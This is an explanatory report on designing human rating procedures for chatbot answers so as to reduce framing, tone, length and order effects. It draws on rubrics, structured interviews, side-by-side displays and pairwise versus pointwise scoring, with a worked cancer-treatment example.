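Raters with plenty of time may still spend it on whatever the wording brings to mind. A rubric gives them specific things to look for instead. A developer might replace "Is this a good answer?" with "Does it give the correct dose?" and "Does it say when to see a doctor?"

The developer picks the rubric's criteria before raters see the answer, so the answer's framing has less influence on what they consider. Raters score the criteria one at a time, which should stop an encouraging opening sentence from raising the score for, say, the dose recommended in a medical answer. They give the overall verdict last, or a formula computes it from the scores, so they are less likely to form an early impression and then defend it. This works only if raters judge the criteria separately.

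### Criteria that tone can affect

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take for a headache. Two possible answers give the same dose, daily limit and warnings, but one opens with "Paracetamol is very safe at the recommended dose" and the other with "Paracetamol can cause fatal liver damage above the recommended dose".

| Criterion | Can the tone change the score? |
|---|---|
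| States the correct dose | Very little, if raters have the correct dose in front of them |
| Warns against combining products that contain paracetamol | Very little, because the warning is either there or missing |
| Explains the risk to the liver clearly | Somewhat, because a vivid warning may seem clearer |
| Shows appropriate caution | A lot, because the reassuring version may seem careless |
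| Would help a worried user | A lot, because the alarming version is unpleasant to read |

The developer could replace the criterion "shows appropriate caution" with "says when to get medical help", because tone has little effect on how raters score the second. But an answer can include that advice and still sound so relaxed that the user ignores it, so a rubric that leaves out tone will sometimes miss real differences in quality. Scoring tone as a separate criterion lets the developer decide how much it counts.

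Raters can score specific qualities of an answer, though not very consistently. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), three people rated 140 pairs of chatbot answers to questions that described the same probabilities as gains or as losses, without knowing which answer came from which version. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated answers to the loss version as presenting the proposed action as riskier (3.51 versus 3.24) and giving more direct guidance (3.55 versus 3.23). Agreement was modest, with an alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.57 for risk and 0.48 for directness. The differences were in the answers, so they are not evidence that the raters were susceptible to framing.

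### Structured interviews and mediating assessments

The strongest evidence for scoring criteria before reaching a verdict comes from job interviews. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) reports that dozens of studies found hiring decisions to be more accurate after structured interviews, in which interviewers rated several key traits before evaluating the candidate as a whole.

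Kahneman developed an early rubric for the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit an overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six attributes instead, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. Interviewers also made a useful intuitive rating after scoring the attributes, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

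The mediating assessments protocol applies the same idea to business decisions. A board considering an acquisition would first choose a few key questions, such as how well the two companies' cultures fit. It would rate the evidence on each question separately and discuss the deal as a whole only once it could see all the ratings. In a Washington Post interview that the NZ Herald published, Kahneman said that one essential purpose was "basically to delay intuition".

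Structured interviews also standardise the questions and rating scales, so their accuracy may not come entirely from separate scoring. There is much less evidence for the protocol itself. Kahneman and colleagues describe a venture capital firm whose members believed the protocol had improved several investments, but say that measuring its effects will take years. None of this work tested framing. In Wilson and Schooler's experiment on psychology courses, students who rated every detail did worst, so a long list of details may not work as well as a few important criteria.

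### Agreement among raters

Recent studies show that people using a rubric don't always agree. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people checked whether 90 chatbot responses broke a particular rule, and they agreed on 88.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.76. But in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), where people scored students' written answers, agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and 5 of 31 in economics.

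*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared people's scores with those of language models on student essays and on chatbot responses to instructions. Giving the models representative examples and more context tended to increase their agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. The human scores came from existing datasets, and only the models saw the edited rubrics, so we can't tell whether the edits would have helped human raters.

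All three studies are about agreement only. They had no framed pairs, so they don't show whether a rubric reduces framing effects.

### Telling better answers from worse ones

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to a merit gap, and its results were discouraging for rubrics. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks and was told to make its analysis excellent, good or intermediate. Then 51 lawyers judged the answers. On some tasks a lawyer scored three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written, and on others the lawyer saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one.

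The answer from the higher quality level won 66.9% of the direct comparisons. It got the higher rubric score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, when chance would give 50%. Rubric judgments took a median of 4.7 minutes each, compared with 1.9 for direct comparisons. When the researchers compared answers of different quality on individual criteria, about three quarters were ties.

These results don't show that lawyers judge better without a rubric. The lawyers who used one scored each answer separately, while the others compared two at once, and comparing answers may have caused much of the difference. The rubrics may also have left out qualities the researchers had varied, such as nuance.

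The better answers were also usually longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 new comparisons and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that about 66% of the direct comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would lower the direct comparisons' figure from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. Some of the extra length may have reflected real merit, since a thorough legal answer takes more words. The researchers made no similar estimate for the rubric scores.

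### Style, length and tone

Overall scores often correlate strongly with length. In one set of essays in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), people's overall scores correlated with word count at 0.71. A rubric could weaken this link, but its effect may depend on what it contains. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected difficult comparisons, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident-sounding. Language models acting as judges picked the better answer about 27 percentage points more often with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. This result may not apply to human raters.

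No published experiment seems to have compared the framing gap with and without a rubric. In the closest one, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer questions in a cautious or an assertive tone. Crowd workers then checked each answer for errors, with a separate yes-or-no question for each kind. The researchers themselves checked a sample of the answers.

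| Tone | Answers that crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers found factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, but the crowd workers marked them as wrong less than a third as often. Tone influenced even a question about facts, although the workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The content of the answers changed along with the tone, so this wasn't a pure test of framing. The comparison also can't show whether asking separate questions reduced the influence of tone, because nobody judged factual accuracy in any other way.

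The same study found a halo effect, in which raters' impressions of a response on one criterion affected their scores on others. When shown responses that belonged to a different question, raters correctly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though appearing under the wrong question doesn't make a response less factual. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found a similar problem in language models acting as judges, which tended to give similar scores on every criterion even when an answer was clearly weaker on some. Scoring each criterion independently reduced the problem but took more work.

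Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, found that crowd workers were no better at spotting errors when they judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Wu and Aji converted people's choices between answers into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and can be used to estimate how often one kind of answer would beat another. On accuracy alone, a short correct answer would beat a short one with several major errors only 51% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 55% under a single overall verdict. Length influenced the accuracy ratings more than major errors did, since a correct answer of about 100 words would beat an equally correct one of about 50 words 63% of the time. Expert raters were better at spotting the errors, though they missed some.

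Adding an "accuracy" criterion isn't enough if raters can't or won't check the facts. A developer can make checking easier by, for example, showing the correct dose beside a question about a drug, so that raters compare two numbers instead of deciding whether the answer sounds trustworthy. This should help with known facts, but it does little for a criterion such as "appropriate caution".

### The rubric as a frame

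A rubric is also a frame, chosen by its author, and raters who use the same rubric may agree only because they have all learned to look at the answer the author's way. Suppose one criterion is "gives the survival rate". Every careful rater will give a point to "85% survive" and none to "15% die", so raters will agree perfectly while the framing gap on that criterion is 100 percentage points.

The experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show how easily a designer can move people towards a chosen standard. Besides changing the question in their delivery game, the researchers trained people to judge routes by one of two standards. Ten people learned to add up the points the vehicle collected on the part of the route they saw. Another ten learned to judge how good its decisions were compared with the best possible ones. A route that picks up a coin but heads away from the goal can win under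 the first standard and lose under the second. All participants, including ten who had no such training, had learned the same rules and point values.

Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended standard significantly better. In another experiment, with 124 people, displaying one of the two measures beside each route moved choices towards that measure, although nobody told participants to use it. When people were trained in one game and tested in another, the habit of adding up points carried over but the habit of judging decisions did not, perhaps because the calculation was tiring.

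Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this influence as useful because a training algorithm has to assume something about how people choose, and it learns more easily from people who choose that way. But choosing that way didn't guarantee a better result. Choices from people who had learned to judge decisions helped an algorithm work out the game's point values, while choices from people who had learned to add up points gave comparatively poor results. The researchers attribute the poor results to the difficulty of recovering the values from such choices.

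A rubric can influence raters' overall verdicts. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores from raters who had first checked for a list of errors followed those errors more closely than scores from raters who hadn't seen the list. This is helpful unless the list leaves out something important, in which case it is harmful.

Defenders of rubrics can reply that raters who give an overall verdict also use some standard, but each rater chooses it privately and may change it from one item to the next. A rubric puts the standard in writing, so other people can criticise it, and the same rubric applies to both versions of a framed answer. If raters must use it to record how many patients survive and how many die, the rubric may reduce the effect of the answer's wording, even though it imposes a view of what matters.

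This is a good reply as long as the developer tests the rubric. The developer could have people write two rubrics for the same task without seeing the answers or each other's work. If the rubrics favour different answers, agreement among raters using the same rubric mostly reflects its author's choices. Zhang and colleagues had two people write criteria for each task from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria both supported. This prevents authors from tailoring criteria to an answer they like, but two authors can still share an assumption.

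### Choosing and ordering the criteria

A short list of items is usually best for judging an answer's quality. Kahneman and colleagues recommend a handful of assessments, and most of Zhang and colleagues' rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items. Each item should cover one quality. With an item like "accurate and reassuring", raters have to decide how to score an answer that is only one of the two.

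Longer lists can be better when raters only have to notice whether something is present. In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers which household activities appeared in short videos. Workers found 56.3% of the known activities when they answered one question per viewing and 45.0% when they answered 52 at once, with a sharp drop beyond five to seven questions. But answering all 52 questions about a video took 8.6 minutes one at a time and 1.1 minutes together. For the same money, several workers could go through the long list, and together they found more activities.

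Pooling worked because different workers missed different activities. It would be less effective against framing, because raters who read the same reassuring answer are likely to overlook the same omission.

Kahneman and colleagues advise assessing make-or-break criteria first. In the paracetamol example, raters would start with the dose, so they would check a fact before thinking about tone. The order of questions can change the labels people give, so the developer should keep it the same in every frame or randomise it separately within the factual criteria and within the tonal ones.

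Concrete criteria reduce the influence of framing, but they can miss anything the rubric's author didn't foresee. Abstract criteria cover more, but raters can use them to interpret the same feature in opposite ways. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes AI evaluators that praised a feature of a text under one authorship label and criticised it under another. A human rater could similarly call the same plain sentence "calm" in a reassuring answer and "cold" in an alarming one. A reasonable compromise is to use concrete criteria wherever the developer can name the fact to check for, and to add one or two abstract ones with an example of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer.

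### Weights and a free overall verdict

Simple averages are easy to explain, but they let minor strengths make up for a serious fault. With five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, a dangerous answer that gets only the dose wrong scores 80%, while an answer that gives the right dose but fails on caution and on helping a worried user scores 60%. The developer can prevent this by capping the total when an answer fails an essential criterion.

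Weights also determine how much of a framing effect reaches the total. If tone shifts approval by 20 points on two of five equally weighted criteria and has no effect on the others, the framing gap in the total is 8 points. If those two criteria together carry a tenth of the weight, the gap is 2 points. The developer shouldn't choose weights just to shrink this gap, because the surest way to shrink it is to ignore tone even where it matters. It is better to set the weights in advance and report the framing gap and the merit gap for each criterion.

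Kahneman and colleagues advise against combining the scores with explicit weights, so that experienced executives can use informed judgment at the end. A developer training a reward model needs some way to combine the scores, but can still ask raters for an overall verdict after they complete the rubric, as the army's interviewers did after scoring the attributes.

That verdict is only a partial check, because the rubric has already influenced it. It would be better to have separate raters give overall verdicts on a sample without seeing the criteria. If they often prefer an answer with a low rubric score, the rubric may have left something out, or they may be reacting to the frame. The developer can tell which by showing other raters the same answers in the opposite tone. If the preference follows the tone, the rubric probably shouldn't reflect it, but if raters still prefer the same content,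 their reasons may suggest a missing criterion.

### Whether to force an answer on every item

Requiring raters to score every criterion, so that they don't skip any, can make them less accurate. In another of their experiments, Sigurdsson and colleagues gave workers a list of 26 questions about each of 100 videos. Some workers ticked a box only when an activity was present, while others had to answer yes or no to every question.

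| Format | Share of known activities found (recall) | Share of ticked activities that were correct (precision) | Minutes per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick only what is present | 63.3% | 88.8% | 1.6 |
| Answer every question | 55.7% | 84.6% | 2.2 |

The researchers suggest that workers were already trying hard and that the extra responses only confused them. It was better for workers to concentrate on the video and skim the questions. Most of the questions concerned activities that weren't in the video, so a rubric with five relevant criteria might not have the same problem. A blank box is also ambiguous, because the rater may have judged that the criterion wasn't met or may never have considered it.

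For a short rubric, the developer can require a response to every criterion and include "can't tell" and "doesn't apply" as choices. Raters who don't know the correct dose of a drug then don't have to guess from how confident the answer sounds. If "can't tell" is common on a factual criterion, raters probably need a reference answer or more expertise. For a long list of possible errors, it is usually better to have raters tick only the errors they find, and to plant some errors to measure how many they miss.

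## Showing raters both frames or several options together

A rubric changes what raters look for, but each rater still reads the answer in only one wording. Developers can also give raters something to compare it with. This is often called showing answers "side by side", but the phrase is used for two different methods. One is to show the same content in two frames, such as an answer with the survival rate next to a copy with the death rate. The other is to show two different answers to the same question and ask which is better. The second method helps raters judge each answer but doesn't change how either one is framed.

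### Answering both versions

LeBoeuf and Shafir tested the effect of seeing both frames in a follow-up to their experiment on written reasons. In Study 2, 292 Princeton undergraduates answered both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, and both versions of the election problem, about 25 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between. The programs and candidates had different names in each version, so that students wouldn't recognize the problem from the names.

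In the disease problem, 72% of students chose the same option both times, and in the election problem, 62% did. Students who scored high on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, were more consistent.

| Need for cognition | Consistent on disease | Consistent on election | Consistent on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 79% | 68% | 52% |
| Low | 65% | 56% | 33% |

Students high in need for cognition were as susceptible to the first frame as everyone else, but more likely to stand by their first answer, so these figures don't show that they resist framing. Among all students, 25% of those who first read about lives saved chose the gamble in their first answer, compared with 57% of those who first read about deaths. In the election problem, the gap in first answers was 16 points. Need for cognition made no detectable difference to either gap.

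Raters who give the same verdict under both wordings can therefore still be influenced by the one they read first. Suppose 70% of raters who read the survival wording first approve of an answer, compared with 50% of those who read the death wording first, and all of them keep their verdict when they see the other version. Comparing each rater's two verdicts would show no framing gap, but approval would still differ by 20 percentage points depending on which version raters read first.

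Study 2 shows how much such a comparison can hide. In the disease problem, 28% of students switched, 21% in the direction expected from the frames and 7% in the other. That makes a gap of 14 points, less than half the 32-point gap in the first answers. Since half the students saw each frame first, the 14 points are the average of the gaps in the first and second answers. The gap in the second answers must therefore have been about −4 points, or practically none. By then students had seen both wordings, and the influence of the first roughly cancelled that of the second.

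LeBoeuf and Shafir think the more reflective students noticed that the two problems were the same and wanted to avoid contradicting themselves. As support, they cite a 2002 experiment by Levin and colleagues that separated the two versions by a week, which makes the match harder to notice. With that gap, need for cognition no longer predicted who was consistent.

### Both versions at the same time

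A developer could put both versions on one screen to make it obvious that they match. In *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues had 1,846 participants answer both versions of 12 problems over two sessions at least a day apart. One problem described a man who gets "80% of his calories from non-dessert foods" or, in the other version, 20% from desserts, and asked how healthy he was. Some participants saw both versions of half the problems together in each session, while others saw one version of every problem in each session. The researchers also had some participants answer quickly and others slowly, and let the rest go at their own pace.

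People who saw both versions together were more consistent. Time pressure made them less consistent, but making them slow down did no better than letting them choose their own pace. This agrees with the evidence that removing time pressure helps more than imposing a wait.

In a separate study, Lawson and colleagues varied which version came first on the page. When the gain version came first, more people chose the sure option in both versions. They apparently answered the first version and then matched their second answer to their first, without working out what they would prefer regardless of wording. A developer could ask for a single verdict after the rater has read both versions, so there would be no second answer to match. But the first version could still set the rater's opinion, so this procedure needs its own test.

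### A negative frame outlasts a positive one

The later frame sometimes has more influence than in these experiments, and its influence depends on whether it is positive or negative. Sparks and Ledgerwood's *Age Attenuates the Negativity Bias in Reframing Effects* pooled eight studies with 2,452 Mechanical Turk participants. In one study, people read that budget cuts had threatened 10,000 jobs, and either that the governor had saved 40% of them or that 60% had been lost. They rated their attitude on a 100-point scale, then read the same fact in the opposite frame, presented as "additional information", and rated their attitude again.

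The table shows the average attitudes for a participant of average age (41), calculated from the published coefficients.

| Order of frames | After the first frame | After both frames | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, then negative | 64 | 47 | −17 |
| Negative, then positive | 43 | 53 | +10 |

Bad news changed people's views more than good news did. Sparks and Ledgerwood attribute this to negative descriptions sticking in the mind. In earlier research by Ledgerwood and Boydstun, people took longer to solve arithmetic problems that required converting a negative description into a positive one than problems that required the reverse. However, the negative follow-up about jobs came from the governor's critics, which may complicate the comparison because people may respond differently to critics.

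Seeing both frames reduced the gap between the two groups from 21 points to 6, and the remaining gap favoured whichever frame came last. It also lowered the average attitude from about 54 to 50. A developer who always shows the survival wording first would get lower scores than one who always shows it last. Randomising the order for each item, and recording it, prevents this difference from favouring some answers over others. But it doesn't undo the overall drop, so scores from raters who saw both frames aren't comparable with scores from raters who saw one.

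The asymmetry shrank with age, from 12 points at age 20 to 7 at age 40 and fewer than 3 at age 60, where it was no longer statistically significant. An order effect measured on young raters may therefore not apply to older ones. But the effect of the first frame grew with age, from about 16 points at 20 to 26 at 60, so older raters are not safer from framing.

These participants moved towards the later frame, while those in Lawson and colleagues' study stayed close to the earlier one. The instructions may explain the difference, because "additional information" gives people a reason to revise their opinion, while two matching questions give them a reason to repeat their answer. Developers should tell raters plainly that both versions report the same fact.

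### Stating both sides in one description

A developer can give raters one description that states both the survival rate and the death rate, instead of two separate versions. Raters then answer only once, so they have no earlier answer to defend. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that McNeil and colleagues had some success with combined descriptions in 1988.

The positive and negative information has to match across the options. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024), DeKay and Dou wrote nine descriptions of the options in each frame. Some gave only the positive information, some only the negative and some both. They paired every gain description with every loss description to make 81 variants of the framing experiment, which they tested on samples of 906 and 521 people. Depending on the combination, the usual framing pattern can grow, disappear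 or reverse.

In DeKay's larger follow-up, the framing effect persisted even when the descriptions were matched and complete, so a description that includes both frames should reduce the effect but not eliminate it. One frame still has to come first, and an introductory sentence about "saving lives" can slant how raters read everything after it.

Rating tasks have a further difficulty because the frame is usually part of the answer being rated. If the developer rewrites "85% survive" as "85% survive and 15% die", raters are no longer judging what the model wrote. A better method is to leave the answer unchanged and put the missing figure in a note beside it. Raters then judge the original wording with both figures available, and the reward model learns to predict that judgment from the original wording. Raters may consider the omission of the death rate a fault, which is a legitimate judgment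 about the answer's content.

A note that adds the death figure to a survival figure, or the reverse, puts both frames in one display, so testing it requires four displays: the answer with survival figures alone, the answer with death figures alone, and each of these with the note. If the note works, ratings will differ less between the last two displays than between the first two, and raters will distinguish sound answers from flawed ones as well as they do without it.

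### Counter-frames and mixed discussion

People can also learn the other frame from someone else. In a 2004 experiment, the political scientist James Druckman gave people the disease problem and three other problems. Some read only one frame. Others also read a counter-frame, which restated the problem in the opposite terms, or discussed the problem in a small group. In some groups everyone had read the same frame, and in others members had read different ones. Counter-frames and mixed groups greatly reduced the framing effects and often eliminated them. Discussion among people who had read the same frame reduced the effects less reliably.

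This is one of the more encouraging results in the framing literature, but discussion in mixed groups can close the gap without improving anyone's reasoning. Suppose 70% of raters approve of an answer in the survival wording and 50% approve in the death wording. If every group has equal numbers from each side and settles on one verdict, approval will be the same on both sides, even if each group simply gave in to its loudest member. If raters instead form groups of three who all read the same wording, and each group adopts its majority view, approval rises from 70% to 78% for the survival wording and stays at 50% for the death wording, so the gap grows from 20 points to 28.

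The developer can test whether discussion helped by including flawed answers. If mixed groups reject more of them than individuals do, members are probably learning from each other. If they don't, the developer could get the same result for less money by collecting separate verdicts on the two wordings and assigning their average to both. Averaging removes the framing gap from the training data for those items, but it doesn't make individual raters less susceptible to framing.

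### Comparing different answers

The second kind of side-by-side display, with two different answers, is already standard in RLHF. It changes judgments because some qualities are hard to assess without a comparison. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one in good condition ($24 against $20), while people who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but a torn cover is easy to notice. Hsee called this explanation the evaluability hypothesis.

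*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) describes similar reversals. In one, people would pay more for a small portion of ice cream in an overfilled cup than for a large portion in a half-empty one when they saw each separately, but not when they saw the two together.

Their own experiment tested whether comparison also makes people rely less on stereotypes. Participants acting as employers chose someone to do a second round of a task, either adding numbers or finding words in a grid, and earned a dollar for each of that person's correct answers. They knew each candidate's sex and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. They could instead take a random person from the pool. Some employers saw one candidate. Others saw a man and a woman together, one with a score of 10 and the other with a 9. Men and women did about equally well at both tasks.

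| Candidate for the arithmetic task | Chosen when seen alone | Chosen when seen with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |

Employers choosing at random would have picked a given candidate 50% of the time when they saw one alone and 33% of the time when they saw a pair, because a pair gave them three options. This difference explains only a small part of the drop from 65% to 3%. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers who judged candidates separately chose the weaker performer, against 8% of those who compared them.

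Bohnet and colleagues offer two explanations. Comparison may lead people to reason more carefully, or the extra candidate may give them more information, including evidence against the stereotype. Both explanations predict the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The evidence that comparison made employers use the scores is stronger than the evidence that it made them disregard sex, because only the greater use of scores was statistically significant when the researchers tested both changes in one analysis.

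Raters who compare chatbot answers could benefit in a similar way. A list of three side effects looks complete until the rater sees an answer that lists six. An answer that gives the death rate can also remind raters that "85% survive" means 15% die. But the employers had a single number for performance, and one candidate in every pair was better. Raters seldom have such a number, and many pairs of answers are about equally good. If the only visible difference is that one answer says "85% survive" and the other "15% die", raters who are forced to choose can only base their choice on the frame.

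Comparison also draws attention to differences that nobody would notice in a single answer, an effect Hsee and Jiao Zhang later named distinction bias. Chatbot users usually read only one answer, so a slightly warmer opening may win a comparison but make no difference to them. Errors such as a wrong dose matter even when the user doesn't notice them, so comparison is more useful for finding errors and omissions than for judging tone. However, a pairwise verdict mixes the two.

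### Scores and pairwise choices

Developers can have raters score each answer separately instead of comparing answers, but the two methods often give different results. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, independently, choices between pairs of the same answers. They then checked whether people chose the answer with the higher score. The two methods disagreed in about 59% of 500 comparisons.

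That figure makes the disagreement between the methods sound worse than it is, because in three quarters of the disagreements one method gave a tie and the other a preference.

| Result | Share of human comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same result | 40.6% |
| Equal scores, but a preference in the direct comparison | 27.5% |
| Different scores, but "equal" in the direct comparison | 17.5% |
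| The methods favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Where both methods produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time. In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged the same pairs twice by the same method gave the same judgment 68% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary noise could account for most of the reversals. A developer would have to repeat each method on the same items to find out how much the method itself contributes to them.

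It is also unclear which qualities each method favours. Bansal and colleagues report that people gave denser answers higher scores but looked more for accuracy when comparing answers. But in an example the paper discusses at length, raters preferred the denser answer when comparing and scored it lower when rating.

The choice between scoring and pairwise comparison can also affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on pairwise choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. When human judges compared the selected answers with those from a stronger model, the pairwise reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-based one by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the pairwise model and 5 for the score-based one. A developer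 who tests a new protocol only by the method that produced its training data may therefore overestimate the improvement.

Irrelevant style seems to matter more when judges compare answers than when they score each one separately, at least when the judges are language models. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers and recorded which one a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, telling it to leave every fact and error unchanged. The rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those inferred from separate scores.

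Tripathi and colleagues also tested something like a gap in merit by comparing answers that followed three formatting instructions with answers that broke one, two or three of them. Without stylistic changes, pairwise comparison and separate scoring both usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer sounded more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer had broken only one or two instructions. The accuracy of separate scores was stable, so they still reflected merit despite the change in style.

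When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. People in Bansal and colleagues' study called 31% of pairs equal, so these results may exaggerate the problem for human raters. Adherence to formatting instructions is also easier to score than helpfulness.

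There is also a case for comparisons. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites several studies in which people agreed with each other more when they compared two documents than when they graded each one. Raters can say which answer is better without agreeing on what a 5 means. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also identified the better answer more often by comparison than by rubric scores, though length may explain much of that advantage.

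Showing more than two answers can also distort ratings, because an extra option can change how people judge the others, as the third beer did in Simonson's experiment. Tripathi and colleagues had language models rank answers A and B first with C and then with D. The order of A and B reversed in 7–17% of cases. Some of these reversals may be ordinary instability, but a developer who asks for rankings of four or five answers should vary which answers appear together.

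A developer who wants the advantages of both separate and side-by-side rating could have raters score each answer separately, then show them the pair and ask for a choice. If the scores differ by several points and the rater then chooses the higher-scored answer, that is good evidence of a real difference between the answers. If the scores are equal but the choice follows the wording, the comparison has either created or exposed a framing effect.

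### The order of the answers

Whichever answer comes first in a comparison may have an advantage. Most recent measurements concern language models acting as judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve such models in several languages, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs with older models and found that position decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

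The size of the bias towards the first option depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. Changing the labels doesn't remove the bias. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested a model choosing among images, with arbitrary codes in place of the letters A to D. The model still picked the first image 52% of the time, compared with the 28% expected from an even spread.

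Showing replies in a fixed order can make a poor evaluator look highly accurate. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects an earlier version, which reported that a trained evaluator picked the preferred reply 94.9% of the time in a test where that reply always came first. When the researchers tried both orders, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs.

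There seem to be no equally clear measurements for people who rate chatbot answers, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to them. Randomising the order is still worthwhile because it takes little effort. It stops position from favouring one model's answers, but it doesn't recover the information lost when raters choose by position. If position decides 40% of verdicts, those verdicts are effectively random and shrink the better answer's lead by 40%.

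When the judge is a model, the developer can run both orders and keep only the items on which the two verdicts agree. In one variant of the image experiment, this kept 46% of the prompts and more than doubled the judge's advantage over random choice. But the discarded items are often the close ones, where better feedback would be most useful. A human rater would remember the first comparison, so it is better to show the two orders to different people.

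The developer also has to record the order of the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the preference data available to researchers typically contain only the prompt, the answers and a label for the preferred one. Nobody can measure an order effect or a framing gap from such data. Adding two fields that record each answer's position and frame would let researchers measure both.

### A worked example

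Suppose someone with lung cancer asks a chatbot to compare surgery and radiation. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that surgery was substantially more attractive, relative to radiation, when people read the chances of living than when they read the chances of dying. Carleton College's *Options for treating a cancer*, a classroom demonstration, has a stronger version that uses a different frame for each treatment. A chatbot's answer built on the same figures might read:

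"Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, nobody dies during treatment, but 23 die within a year and 78 within five years. I would choose surgery."

A hurried rater will compare 34 survivors after one treatment with 78 deaths after radiation, which makes radiation look far worse than it is. The note beside the answer should give the number of survivors and the number of deaths for both treatments.

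| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

The choice now looks closer, because radiation leaves 9 more survivors after one year and surgery leaves 12 more after five.

For a paired display, the developer puts this table above the original answer and an alternative. The alternative gives the same figures, explains that surgery carries more risk now but offers a better chance of long-term survival, and asks what matters most to the patient. Raters choose the answer that would better help this person decide, or say that the two are about equal. The software randomises which answer is on the left and whether the table lists survivors or deaths first.

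Raters could still make several mistakes. The table has no note that each row includes the deaths in the rows above, so someone might add up the deaths after surgery, get 108 out of 100, and give up on it. Others may look only at the last row because it seems like the final result. Some will judge the treatments instead of the answers and reward whichever answer recommends the treatment they would choose. The original answer's "I would choose surgery" may also sound more competent than a question, especially when the two appear side by side.

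Neither display can reveal the most serious mistake, which is an error shared by both answers and the table. The figures may be out of date, for example, or come from patients much younger than the person asking. Raters who have compared everything carefully may then be more confident in figures that nobody has checked. The developer needs an expert to check the figures before the task begins, and should plant a wrong figure in one answer of some other pairs to see whether raters use the table to catch it.

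## Choosing, combining and testing the steps

Every step described so far takes raters' time, and some can make their verdicts worse. A developer should therefore first try to remove the frame, so that raters never see the wording that could bias them, and then add steps only to reduce any framing effect that remains.

### Finding the frame

A framing effect can come from the item, the question, the screen layout or the rater's assigned role. The developer can find the source by changing one of these at a time in a small trial. If approval changes when only the answer's wording changes, the effect comes from the item. If it changes when the instructions tell raters to imagine they are a worried patient instead of a safety inspector, the effect comes from the role.

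The question is usually the easiest to fix, because the developer wrote it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes research in which people chose between two holidays, one of which had more good features and more bad features than the other. People tended to pick that holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Raters might similarly pick an answer with a very clear explanation and a serious error both when asked which of two answers is better and when asked which is worse.

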